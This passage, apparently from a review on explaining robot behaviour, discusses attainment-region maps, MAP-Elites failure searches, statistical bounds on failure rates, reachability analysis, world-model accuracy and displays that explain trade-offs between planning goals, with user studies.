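*Attainment Regions in Feature-Parameter Space for High-Level Debugging in Autonomous Robots* (Smith and Ramamoorthy, 2021) maps the behaviour of a four-wheeled robot that has to drive up a ramp within a time limit. The ramp's angle varied between 0° and 30°, and some trials had synthetic ice on the ramp. The robot's controller holds the wheels at a target speed, and three numbers called gains determine how it corrects errors. The most important is the proportional gain $K_P$, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to the current error. Most of the maps have the angle on one axis and a gain on the other, so they combine a feature of the surroundings with a setting an engineer can change.

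To make the maps, Smith and Ramamoorthy ran more than 400 simulated trials with different angles, surfaces and gains, and recorded each as a success (1) or a failure (0). They then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fills in the values between trials by assuming that similar conditions give similar results. If $z$ stands for the surroundings, $\theta$ for the gains and $\hat p$ for the estimated chance of success, the attainment region is

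$$\{(z,\theta) : \hat p(z,\theta) \ge 0.8\}$$

The user chooses the threshold of 0.8. The maps colour the region light blue. They also mark each trial as a dot, red for a failure and grey for a success, so a viewer can see which parts of the map are supported by data.

If the ramp is fixed, a user can look along the map's gain axis for a setting inside the region. They can also keep the gains fixed and look along the angle axis for a ramp the robot can manage, which comes close to a limit a building manager could use. In one example, the robot was outside the region at about 22° with ice, and the nearest solutions were to lower the ramp to 8° or remove the ice. The maps also showed that the other two gains made no difference and that a high $K_P$ could be harmful on ice.

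The program can also propose a repair by finding the smallest change that brings the robot into the region. This puts the robot at the region's edge, where the map predicts one failure in five and a small error in the map matters most. On the real robot, an initial $K_P$ of 0.05 failed on an icy ramp of about 13.5°, where the map predicted success 52% of the time. The program proposed 0.5, for which the map predicted 80.2%, and the robot then succeeded in all three trials. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a robot with a 52% chance of success would also pass three trials about 14% of the time.

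### Filling a map with the worst cases

Spreading trials over the whole range works for a ramp, but less well when a robot shares a task with a person. The outcome then depends on where every object stands and how the person moves, and failures may be rare. MAP-Elites is a search program for such cases. It is a quality diversity method, which means it looks for many solutions that differ in specified ways instead of one best solution. When engineers use it for testing, each solution is a situation, and situations score higher the worse the robot does in them.

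Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, applied quality diversity to a robot arm under shared control. A person steers the arm towards a bottle with a joystick, while the robot works out which bottle they want and helps move the arm to it. Fontaine and Nikolaidis wanted to know how imprecise the steering could be, and how close together the bottles could be, before the robot failed. As with RoCUS, the single worst situation was of little interest, since it would be a person who keeps pushing the joystick the wrong way.

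The user has to supply an objective and the measures. The objective is the number the program tries to make as bad as possible, here the time taken to reach the right bottle, up to a cut-off at 10 seconds. The measures are the axes of the map. One was the distance between the two bottles, in 25 intervals. The other was the person's deviation from a straight path, in 100 intervals. Together they make a grid of 2,500 cells. The search then goes as follows:

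1. Generate 100 situations at random. Each consists of the positions of the bottles and five sideways deviations, of up to 5 centimetres, in the simulated person's path.
2. Run the robot in each situation, and record the time and the two measures.
3. Use the measures to find the cell where the situation belongs. If the cell is empty, or if the robot was faster in the situation already there, store the new one. Otherwise, discard it.
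4. Pick a stored situation at random, mutate it by shifting the bottles and the path slightly, and go back to step 2.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis stopped each search after 10,000 runs, which took about 20 minutes on a 64-core processor. On average, the search filled 63% of the cells, compared with 48% for the same number of random situations. When they replaced the deviation axis with an estimate of how rationally the person steered, the figures were 63% and 22%. Random situations cover the map poorly because a user is nearly perfect only when all five deviations are close to zero, which rarely happens by chance. MAP-Elites reaches those cells by making small changes to situations it has already stored.

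Some failures were unsurprising, such as when very imprecise steering led the robot to the wrong bottle. But the robot also failed with an almost perfect user if one bottle stood directly behind the other. It approached the nearer bottle on its way to the farther one and stopped there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the formula the robot uses to guess the person's goal, which favours any object near the arm. The simulated person also pushed more gently when the arm was close to the next point on their path, so the robot's own motion cancelled the push. A real user could free the arm by pushing as hard as possible against the robot's motion. When the researchers removed the faulty term from the formula, the robot reached the right bottle. They also reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a real joystick.

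The researchers found this explanation by replaying the stored runs. The map showed failures for a nearly perfect user, but neither axis recorded whether the bottles stood in a line. Someone who looked only at the colours might have blamed the distance between the bottles and set a minimum spacing. A map of this kind should therefore let its user click on a cell and watch the run behind it.

### Predicting runs to save time

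Ten thousand runs are practical when each lasts a few seconds. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) also studied a task in which a person labels packages while a robot arm stamps them. Each run of this task takes a couple of minutes, so they trained a neural network as a surrogate, or stand-in, for the simulator. The network predicts which parts of the workspace the person and the robot will occupy, then uses this to predict the completion time and the measures.

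The program uses the surrogate's predictions to search for bad situations and runs the promising ones in the simulator. The results go into the final map and the surrogate's training data, so the surrogate becomes more accurate with each round. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that a situation is bad, the simulated run reveals the mistake. The final map therefore contains only simulated outcomes, though the predictions influence which situations are simulated.

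In two of three comparisons, the surrogate versions produced significantly better maps than MAP-Elites from the same number of simulated runs, and in the third there was no significant difference. They saved time overall only in the labelling task, because when runs are short, training and consulting the network takes more time than it saves. *FATE-VLA* (2026) describes a similar program for testing robots that follow written instructions. It reports more failures, and more varied ones, than random testing found on four robot policies.

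### What the colour stands for

A MAP-Elites archive is the finished grid of stored situations, and each cell shows the worst run the program found there. If one situation in a thousand makes the robot fail and the search finds it, the cell looks the same as one in which the robot always fails. Longer searches also make the map look worse, although the robot hasn't changed. A hospital that banned its robot from every red cell might therefore lose a lot of useful service to avoid very rare failures.

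A cell without a failure isn't necessarily safe either. The bottle experiment's 10,000 runs filled about 1,575 cells, an average of roughly six runs per cell. Bhatt and colleagues repeated the experiment and found failures where the user steered almost perfectly and the bottles stood far apart, a region where MAP-Elites had found none. In a later review, *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, Nikolaidis (2024) interprets one archive for this task as showing that the robot never runs out of time once the bottles are more than a certain distance apart. There is good reason to expect this, because the person's goal is easier to guess when the bottles are well separated. But the earlier map would have supported a similar conclusion about a region where failures were later found.

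Empty cells are the easiest to misread. A cell may be empty because the combination is impossible, such as two bottles whose centres are closer together than the width of a bottle, or because the search never tested it. In the second case, nobody knows what the robot would do. A display should at least give the two cases different colours, and neither should be the colour for success.

The colour can also mislead if engineers designed the map for a different purpose. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for scenes that cause trouble for vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran the robot four times in each scene and scored the scene by the share of runs that failed, but gave it a score of 0 if all four failed. They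 wanted to retrain the robot on its own successes in difficult scenes, and a scene with no successes is useless for that. Retraining raised one model's success rate on difficult scenes it had not trained on from 38% to 82%. But a person using these scores to decide where to forbid the robot could not distinguish scenes where it failed every run from scenes where it never failed.

### How many runs a safe-looking cell needs

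To turn a cell's colour into a failure rate, the program has to draw situations at random within the cell, in the proportions in which they occur, and count the failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 runs without a failure, the bound is 13.9%. The first section's figure for 20 deliveries, 16.8%, is higher because it came from a two-sided interval. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the user needs 299 runs without a failure, since $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.99 \approx 298.1$. If any run fails, the user must start a longer series.

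| Runs in a cell, none of them a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Runs for a map of 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 400 |
| 20 | 14% | 2,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 5,900 |
| 299 | 1% | 29,900 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 299,500 |

A simulator running at the speed of the bottle experiment could produce 29,900 runs in about an hour. The same number of runs on the real floor would take 83 days, even if the robot handled all of the roughly 360 daily transport requests at the Freiburg hospital. The hospital also could not spread these runs evenly across the map.

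A map also has many cells, so some will look safe by chance. If the robot runs 20 times in each of 100 cells and has a 14% chance of failing on every run, about five cells will still show no failures. A user looking for safe conditions will pick those cells. Before relying on them, the user should run the robot there again and count only the new runs.

Methods like the Gaussian process need fewer runs because they estimate each cell partly from its neighbours. This is reasonable where behaviour changes gradually, but it blurs sudden changes, which are often what the user is looking for. Runs from MAP-Elites cannot go into the formula, since the program chose them for being close to known trouble. One answer is to find the trouble with a search and measure it with separate random runs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer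 and colleagues, 2023) combines the two tasks by repeatedly refitting one surrogate and using it both to guide the search for failures and to estimate the probability of failure.

### Computed reachable sets

All of these maps come from samples, but engineers can also calculate a safety boundary from equations for how the robot moves. In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, they first define what counts as a failure, such as a collision. They then compute every state from which the worst disturbances the model allows, such as a gust or a person's movements, would cause a failure no matter how the robot responds. These states form the backward reachable set, and all other states form the safe set.

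For the hospital robot in a corridor too narrow for swerving, the calculation fits on one line. Let $v$ be its speed, $a$ its strongest braking, $d$ the distance to a person and $w$ the fastest the person might walk towards it. The robot takes $v/a$ seconds to stop. It will hit the person while still moving if

$$d < \frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{w\,v}{a}$$

At 54 metres a minute (0.9 metres a second), the robot needs 0.81 metres to stop for someone standing still, assuming it brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. If the person is walking towards it at a porter's pace of 1.2 metres a second, it needs 2.97 metres. On a plot of distance against speed, the boundary is a curve that is easy to draw. It covers everyone who walks at up to 1.2 metres a second, including people who never appeared in a test run.

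The guarantee holds only if the equations describe the robot and its surroundings accurately. If a wet floor halves the braking force, both distances double. The safe set also shows only where the robot could avoid a crash, so a robot outside the danger zone may still crash if its policy brakes too late. Engineers have to either override the policy and brake the robot at the boundary, or do a separate calculation for the policy it actually follows. A sampled map can be made without equations and shows how the actual policy behaves, including its mistakes.

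Computation is the other obstacle, because the standard method works on a grid of states. With 100 points per quantity, a grid of distance and speed has 10,000 states, and a grid of six quantities has a trillion. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes ways around this that rely on strong assumptions about the system or on learning. Neural networks can approximate safe sets for systems with many more quantities, but *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) points out that the results carry no formal guarantee. A picture of a learned safe set may look exactly like a picture of a proven one, so the display needs to state which it shows.

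### Two axes out of many

A flat map can show only two conditions. The six in the hospital example (width, floor, load, lighting, crowding and battery) make 15 possible pairs. For each pair, the other four conditions have 81 combinations at three levels each, so a complete set would contain 1,215 maps, more than anyone will look at. If the designer holds the other conditions fixed, the map is valid only for those values. If the designer lets them vary, as in most of Smith and Ramamoorthy's maps, one point on the map mixes results from, for example, dry and wet floors. Storing a map with more axes in the computer doesn't help much, because with ten intervals per axis the number of cells grows from 100 for two axes to a million for six.

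The choice of axes also determines whether a user can use the map to limit what the robot does. Users can set limits on ramp angle and corridor width because both are easy to measure before the robot sets off. In one version of the labelling task, the axes were the length of the robot's path and the time it spent waiting, which can be known only after the run. Another version used the highest probability the robot gave to a wrong guess about the person's goal. This helps an engineer distinguish bad guesses from bad motion, but the person working beside the arm cannot see it.

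Zhao and colleagues went furthest in this direction. They varied 25 properties of the scene, including object positions, lighting and camera angle, but built the map's axes from the policy's internal activity at the start of each run. They reduced the thousands of numbers describing this activity to the two combinations that vary most, which capture about half of the variation. This helped the search find scenes that the policy processes differently. But neither axis has a name, so nobody can use the map to limit the robot to certain scenes. The map is also mostly empty, because 3,200 runs at four per scene fill at most 800 of its 10,000 cells.

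Fontaine and Nikolaidis recommend starting with a guess at the axes, studying the failures, and adding axes based on those failures, such as how closely the bottles line up. Sampling with RoCUS could also help identify axes, since it shows which conditions tend to accompany a behaviour. With either method, someone has to look for patterns across runs before the map becomes useful, and so far engineers have done this.

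### Whether to believe the simulator

Nearly all the runs used to make these maps were simulated, and the simulated people are especially crude. The joystick user in the bottle experiment follows a straight line with five kinks. Searches for failures also tend to find the simulator's faults. In Bhatt and colleagues' labelling task, some of the failures came from programming errors, including package positions that the real arm could reach and the simulated one could not. Bhatt and colleagues fixed these errors and recreated four of the remaining failures with a real arm and a person copying the simulated movements. The recreations show that these failures can happen on a real arm, but not how often people would move that way.

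Building an accurate simulation of a ward takes a lot of work, so researchers have turned to world models. These neural networks learn from recordings to predict what the robot's camera will show after each action, so no one has to program the physics. The policy acts on the predicted images as if they were real. Some results are good. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between success rates in its world model and on real robots, across a range of policies.

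A correlation doesn't reveal a constant error, though. A world model that added 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate would still have a perfect correlation. Some world models do seem to overestimate success. In a small comparison with real robots, *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both world models tested made tasks easier than they really were. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes world models that showed the robot completing a task after a grasp that had failed in the reference simulator. Further training focused on the effects of actions reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and almost removed the overall bias.

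For a behaviour map, it matters more whether the edges are in the right place. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this for seven world models. They used a conventional simulator to find pairs of neighbouring conditions between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points, for example because an object had moved or turned slightly. They then ran the same policy in each world model under both conditions. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model understated the change. Even the best model for each kind of change identified the worse of the two conditions only 59% to 76% of the time, while a repeat in the conventional simulator did so at least 95% of the time.

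In one of these pairs, a robot succeeded every time at picking up a bottle turned to −60° and never at −80°. Of seven world models, four predicted that −80° would be easier, one predicted no difference, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. A map made from any of them would have missed the sharp drop in success, and a user could easily have allowed the robot to work at −80°.

Zhang and colleagues studied robot arms and a humanoid handling objects, so their figures may not apply to a robot in a corridor. They also measured the edges against a simulator rather than real robots. But the errors are large, and they affect what a person would read off the map to set a limit. For now, a world model is better for comparing policies roughly or suggesting where to test than for drawing the boundary.

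### Maps and the people who would use them

None of the studies behind these maps tested them with non-experts. Smith and Ramamoorthy present theirs as a tool for system designers, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis interpreted their own archives. Bhatt and colleagues explain that they didn't let people use the robot freely to confirm the failures because the study would have needed precautions against unexpected movements and, since the failures are so rare, a very large number of participants. Those obstacles don't apply to a test of the map itself, in which participants could predict what the robot did in recorded runs without going near it.

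The closest evidence on lay users comes from Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*. They showed 112 people online and 14 in person real test results for robots doing household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator. The online participants saw different combinations of success rates and descriptions of typical failures, for the task itself or a similar one, then watched a video of the robot's attempt. Each kind of information made people feel better able to judge the robot, but success rates had a larger effect than descriptions of failures. Participants wanted both past results and the robot's own estimate for the new task. A behaviour map could show both, with dots for past runs and colour for the estimate. However, these ratings only measure how well informed people felt, and the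 Pac-Man experiment showed that confidence does not always match accuracy.

McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, tested safe sets with users but did not show them a map. They assumed that a supervisor has a mental version of the safe set, which may be inaccurate, and steps in whenever a robot leaves it, even if the robot is in no danger. Their program estimated this mental boundary and kept the robots inside it. Participants raised significantly fewer false alarms than with an ordinary safety controller. Fitting the robot to the supervisor's beliefs in this way improves one part of oversight, which is leaving acceptable behaviour alone. Showing supervisors the computed boundary would instead correct their beliefs to fit the robot, and might also help them notice real danger that their own boundary misses.

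## Showing trade-offs between goals

A trade-off display shows how a robot's behaviour changes as the weights on its goals vary under fixed conditions, whereas a behaviour map varies the conditions and keeps the policy the same. Users need such a display because a weight has no unit and its effect is hard to guess. Raising the weight on privacy from 0.3 to 0.5 may send the robot along a completely different route or change nothing at all.

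### Two routes and three weights

*Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems* (Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A robot has to cross a building quickly, without hitting anything or intruding on people. The private route is shorter, but it goes through one private and one semi-private area and has a partly obstructed stretch. The public route avoids both areas, but it is longer and has a more heavily obstructed stretch.

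The robot drives at a fixed speed, so distance represents travel time. A partly obstructed stretch has a collision cost of 1, and a heavily obstructed one has a cost of 2. Entering a semi-private area adds 1 to intrusiveness, and entering a private one adds 2. The planner, the program that chooses the route, turns each cost into a utility by dividing it by the highest cost of any route and subtracting the result from 1. The worst route for a goal therefore has a utility of 0.

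| Goal | Private route: cost | Private route: utility | Public route: cost | Public route: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 3.414 | 0.147 | 4 | 0 |
| Collisions | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Intrusiveness | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The planner multiplies each utility by its weight, adds the results and chooses the route with the higher score. The three weights, $w_t$ for time, $w_c$ for collisions and $w_i$ for intrusiveness, add up to 1.

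| $w_t$ | $w_c$ | $w_i$ | Score of private route | Score of public route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.147 | 0 | Private |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Private |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.323 | 0 | Private |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.215 | 0.333 | Public |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.073 | 0.5 | Public |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Public |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Public |

Someone who tried only these seven settings would know that the choice flips somewhere between an intrusiveness weight of 0 and one of a third. The exact point follows from the utilities. The robot takes the private route as long as

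$$0.147\,w_t + 0.5\,w_c > w_i$$

If time and collisions have equal weights, each is $(1-w_i)/2$, and the condition becomes

$$0.323\,(1-w_i) > w_i, \quad\text{so}\quad w_i < \frac{0.323}{1.323} \approx 0.24$$

A display could plot the two scores as straight lines against the intrusiveness weight and mark where they cross. The user would then see that three quarters of the slider's range produces the same route. The crossing also moves with the other two weights, from 0.13 if all the remaining weight is on time to 0.33 if it is all on collisions.

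Adding a route that the planner would never choose can still move the switching point. Suppose the building has a third route that is as long and as obstructed as the public one, but with an intrusiveness of 6. The highest intrusiveness is now 6 instead of 3, so the private route's utility for intrusiveness rises from 0 to 0.5, and the switching point moves from 0.24 to 0.39. With an intrusiveness weight of 0.3, the robot would now drive through the private areas, which it would have avoided without the third route.

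A limit avoids this problem. If the user limits intrusiveness to at most 2, the robot cannot take the private route, regardless of the weights or what other routes exist. Any limit below 3 has the same effect here, and a user can check the limit against a floor plan by counting the areas the robot enters. But the limit also forces the robot to take the more obstructed route, and a good display should show this consequence next to the limit.

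### Planning with several goals

Real planners also have to deal with chance. They often describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions possible in each state, the probabilities with which an action leads to other states, and a cost for each goal. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. In Wohlrab and colleagues' model, a state is a location and a speed, and the robot can drive to a neighbouring location or change its speed. If $c_i(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ in state $s$ for goal $i$, the expected total cost of following a policy $\pi$ from $s$ onwards is

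$$J_i(s) = c_i(s,\pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,J_i(s')$$

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) uses a grid world in which each move succeeds with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The expected number of steps to move one square, $J$, satisfies $J = 1 + 0.1J$, so $J$ is about 1.11, and a destination five squares away takes about 5.56 steps on average. With several goals, the planner weights the expected total for each goal, adds them up and finds the policy with the best sum.

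These totals are averages, so an expected 0.4 collisions could mean one collision in four of every ten runs, or two collisions in one of every five runs.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Both routes in the example are Pareto-optimal. When there are two goals, a display can plot each policy as a point. The Pareto-optimal points form a falling line called the Pareto front. A user can read from this line how many extra minutes it takes to avoid a collision.

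As in the first section's speed example, a weight slider may skip parts of this front. For example, three routes might have delays of 2, 7 and 10 and risks of 10, 7 and 2. The middle route is Pareto-optimal, but the planner never chooses it, because its weighted sum is 7 at every slider setting and one of the outer routes always has a sum of 6 or less. A user who tried every setting would conclude that no compromise exists.

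### Sorting policies into strategies

With many locations and three or more goals, nobody can work out the switching points by hand. Wohlrab and colleagues therefore compute a large number of policies and use standard statistical tools to find the pattern. Their main example is a map with 69 locations and 194 connections between them. The method has five steps:

1. Choose combinations of weights spread evenly over the possible range, and compute the best policy for each with PRISM, a program that solves Markov decision processes. This produced 215 policies.
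2. Enter each policy in a table with its weights, its costs and the action it takes at each location.
3. Reduce the table to a few dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the combinations of numerical columns along which the policies differ most. Multiple correspondence analysis (MCA) does the same for columns that contain categories, such as where the robot goes next.
4. Group similar policies into clusters, which Wohlrab and colleagues call strategies.
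5. Pick a location where the strategies part ways and learn a decision tree for it, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the weights that predicts what the robot will do there.

The 215 policies fell into four well-separated clusters, which the researchers labelled by hand as fast, balanced, collision-avoidant and intrusiveness-avoidant. The robot entered many private areas under the collision-avoidant policies and had more collisions under the intrusiveness-avoidant ones. The strategies differed in whether the robot visited a location called L11 and where it went next. It went from L11 to a public area when intrusiveness had a high weight and collisions a low one. It never visited L11 when time had a high weight and intrusiveness a low one. With intermediate weights, such as 0.4 for time and 0.3 each for collisions and intrusiveness, it went from L11 to a private area.

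A hospital manager would probably find it easier to choose among four named strategies than to set three numbers. The decision tree also shows where small changes to the weights matter. In a second example, a simulated fleet of drones searches for targets while trying not to be shot down. At one decision, the fleet descends two levels if the weight on survival is below 0.82, stays level if it is between 0.82 and 0.91, and climbs if it is higher. An operator could move the weight from 0.1 to 0.8 without affecting this decision, but the two thresholds that change it are only 0.09 apart.

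These thresholds are approximate. If the 215 combinations of three weights are spread evenly, neighbouring ones lie about 0.05 apart, so a threshold for the robot's map could easily be off by a few hundredths. Wohlrab and colleagues suggest sampling coarsely first, then more finely near the thresholds. The examples also did not vary the surroundings, so the thresholds are established for only one map.

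The plots also lose information, so two policies can lie close together on a plot and still act differently. In the robot example, the two main dimensions left out 25% of the variance in the numerical table and 22% in the table with categories. For the drones, they left out 35% and 44%.

The program outputs its results as plots in PDF files. To see whether two quantities rise together, for instance, a reader has to judge the angle between two arrows. Wohlrab and colleagues acknowledge that reading the plots takes expertise, and they did not test them with users. In *Supporting the Exploration of Quality Attribute Tradeoffs in Large Design Spaces*, Diaz-Pace, Wohlrab and Garlan (2023) note that nobody had yet reported user studies of such PCA and clustering explanations.

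Diaz-Pace and colleagues tested simpler charts for designing computer systems rather than robots. They sorted 342 possible designs into four clusters by speed, reliability and cost. Nine people with two to more than twenty years of experience in software architecture explored the charts while thinking aloud, looked for planted mistakes and predicted the effects of certain changes.

Participants found most of the mistakes. Most considered the radar chart the easiest. It draws each cluster as a shape with one spoke per goal. Participants had the most trouble with a network chart that linked each design to similar ones, although it was the only chart that showed how to get from one trade-off to another. Some felt the radar chart gave an overview without helping them decide, and one practitioner wanted to reach a decision, "not just see that there are tradeoffs". With nine people and no comparison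 group, the study can't show whether the charts led to better decisions.

### Mixing goals by hand

A user can adjust the mix of goals and watch the route change, instead of studying all the policies at once. In *Interactive multi-objective path planning through a palette-based user interface*, Shaikh, Goodrich and colleagues describe the Adverb Palette, which works like a painter's palette. It has one colour each for "quickly" (a short path), "stealthily" (a path out of sight of enemies) and "safely" (a path away from obstacles). A map shows all the candidate paths in grey. The user drags colours into a dab of paint, and the map highlights the path that fits the mixture. Two drags of "quickly" and one of "safely" make a mixture of 67% "quickly" and 33% "safely".

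Shaikh and colleagues also built a version with three sliders whose values always add up to 100. If the user raises one from 34 to 60, the other two drop from 33 to 20. In a third version, the user clicks points on the map to draw a path and can then look up its scores. The palette keeps earlier mixtures on the screen for comparison, while the sliders let the user discover paths while moving them. Since the palette relies on red, green and blue, it would not work for colour-blind users.

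The search program behind the palette can find compromises that a weighted sum misses. It first finds the best achievable value for each goal, then searches for the path whose largest weighted shortfall from these values is smallest. Of the three routes with delays of 2, 7 and 10, the first and last each fall short by 8 on one goal, while the middle route falls short by 5 on each goal. With equal weights, the program therefore chooses the middle route.

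Matching a path to the user's mixture works less well. The program scores each path between 0 (worst) and 1 (best) on every goal. It then compares these scores $p$ with the mixture $h$ by cosine similarity:

$$\frac{h\cdot p}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

This measures whether the scores are in the same proportions as the mixture, regardless of how high they are. A path that scores 0.3 on all three goals fits an equal mixture perfectly, so it beats a path that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, even though most people would presumably prefer the second path. The grey paths on the map partly make up for this, because a user who sees a promising one can try to reach it with another mixture.

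The abstract of the palette paper suggests that even people without robotics experience can plan paths with it, but the paper's evaluation is the designers' own comparison of the three versions. They planned a user study of which version people like, which is easier to operate and how long each takes. Those criteria would not measure whether people end up with a path that suits their priorities. Shaikh and Goodrich later evaluated a set of such interfaces in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*.

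Hong (2021), a study of weight controls outside robotics, also concentrated on users' attitudes. In it, 117 online participants each searched for places with a one-dimensional and a two-dimensional version of one of three controls. Another eight people tried all six versions and discussed them in interviews. The two-dimensional versions improved several of the users' attitudes, but that is not evidence that users set weights closer to what they wanted.

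For the master's thesis *A quality-focused explainability approach for robot mission planning* at Chalmers University of Technology, Nilsson (2023) built a tool that combines several of these ideas. The user enters weights for time, collisions and intrusiveness. The tool draws the best route for these weights and, in other colours, the best route for each goal alone. It also lists each route's time, collisions and intrusiveness, with the lowest values in bold, and explains the choice of route in a few sentences.

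In one of Nilsson's examples, the robot did not take the fastest route even though time had a weight of 0.8 and collisions 0.2, because the other costs differed by more than the travel times did. This result depends on how the tool makes the costs comparable. It divides each cost by the lowest possible cost for that goal, which is faster to compute than the highest. The choice of divisor can change the route. On the small map in Nilsson's thesis, weights of 0.5 for time, 0.31 for collisions and 0.19 for intrusiveness lead to one route when costs are divided by the lowest cost and the other when they are divided by the highest. On the map with the private and public routes, Nilsson's method would fail because the lowest intrusiveness is 0, and the tool would have to divide by it.

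Nilsson interviewed seven people before building most of the tool and seven afterwards; four people took part both times. In the first round, participants had 45 seconds to find the best route on a very simple map. They struggled with the arithmetic and the time limit, and all expected larger maps to be too complex. In the second round, participants solved tasks by hand, checked their answers with the tool and rated its features. All seven named the list of costs as a favourite.

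According to Nilsson, participants without the tool could explain the robot's choices properly only when a single goal counted, and their explanations improved with each task in which they used it. Practice may also have helped, since there was no comparison group without the tool, and Nilsson did not score the explanations. The cost list's popularity still makes sense, because it shows each route's cost for each goal, so users can compare routes without first understanding the weights.

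### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

A contrastive explanation gives the reason the robot does one thing and not another. For trade-offs, the obvious contrast is a route that does better on one goal and worse on others. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a program that finds such routes automatically.

For each goal $i$, the program asks the planner for another policy $\pi'$ that improves on the current policy $\pi$ by at least $\delta_i$:

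$$J_i(\pi') \le J_i(\pi) - \delta_i$$

It reduces the weight of goal $i$ to almost nothing and keeps the other weights, so that the planner meets this condition with the least loss on the other goals. If no policy can improve on goal $i$, the explanation is that the current value is already the best possible. Otherwise, the explanation shows the alternative on a map, with a sentence about what the robot would gain and lose. Because the program searches using a limit, it can also find compromise routes that no setting of the weights would select.

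The designer has to choose $\delta_i$. If it is very small, the alternative may be almost identical to the plan, and the user may learn little from it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest asking for a larger improvement and accepting a smaller one if necessary.

If the robot in the two-route example planned to take the public route, the display would show the private one as an alternative and state that it is 0.59 units shorter and halves the collision cost, but is more intrusive. Sukkerd and colleagues don't give a total for intrusiveness, since a figure like 3 means nothing to most people. They instead count locations by how intrusive they are, so the text would mention one very intrusive and one somewhat intrusive location.

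They tested the explanations with 106 online participants and analysed the answers of 99. Each participant received a price list, such as one dollar per second of travel time, and judged whether each of three delivery plans shown on a map was the best available at these prices. In half of the scenarios it was, and in the other half the robot had planned with different priorities. One group saw the plan and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other group also saw one to three alternatives with explanations.

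The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high with the explanations (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Sukkerd and colleagues' coefficients imply the following chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question.

| What participants saw | Correct when the plan was the best | Correct when a better plan existed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and its costs | 68% | 44% |
| Plan, costs and explained alternatives | 89% | 75% |

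Participants missed more than half of the plans that didn't match their priorities when they weren't shown the alternatives, and about a quarter when they were. They also became better at accepting good plans, so the explanations improved their judgement rather than simply making them more suspicious. However, they only assessed plans and did not have to stop a moving robot.

Participants' confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4 with the explanations, but it was no lower for the mismatched plans, where they made more mistakes. A manager may therefore feel as sure about a wrong plan as about a right one.

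The result may not fully apply to people with their own priorities. Participants worked with exact prices and could use a calculator. Few hospital managers could say how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid a visit to a private area, though a program can try to learn this from their choices. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the sentences from that of the alternatives. People in the first group had to think of other routes themselves, and a plain list of routes and costs might have helped them just as much.

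Chen and colleagues explain individual moves instead of whole routes. Their program selects critical states much as HIGHLIGHTS does and gives reasons for the action taken in each. In one square of their grid, going east leads to an expected 5.7 further steps and going south to 9.7, so the explanation is that the robot goes east because this is the shortest route. The explanation can also include that going east keeps more options open for later.

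A hundred online participants each looked at three maps with seven kinds of explanation. They rated how well they understood each explanation and how far they trusted it to be correct. Including reasons raised the ratings for understanding. Leaving out non-critical moves saved reading time but lowered those ratings. Contrary to what Chen and colleagues expected, the full version, with critical states and both kinds of reason, did not increase understanding, but participants spent less time on it than on a plain list of every move. The plain list was preferred by 58% of participants, and the version cut down to critical states by 26%.

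Participants in this study did not have to predict a move or spot a bad route, so their ratings measure only how well informed they felt. They preferred the longer list even though it gave no reason for any of the moves, which should make designers cautious about relying on such ratings. Chen and colleagues suspect that people trusted the list because it seemed to contain more information.

### Pictures against text

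Most of these displays combine pictures with text, so it is hard to tell which helps. *VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) compared the two for explaining errors in a plan, though its task did not involve weights. Participants planned how to send a package between two cities by truck and aeroplane. At first, half had the wrong starting place for the package, and the others didn't know that aeroplanes can fly only between certain hubs.

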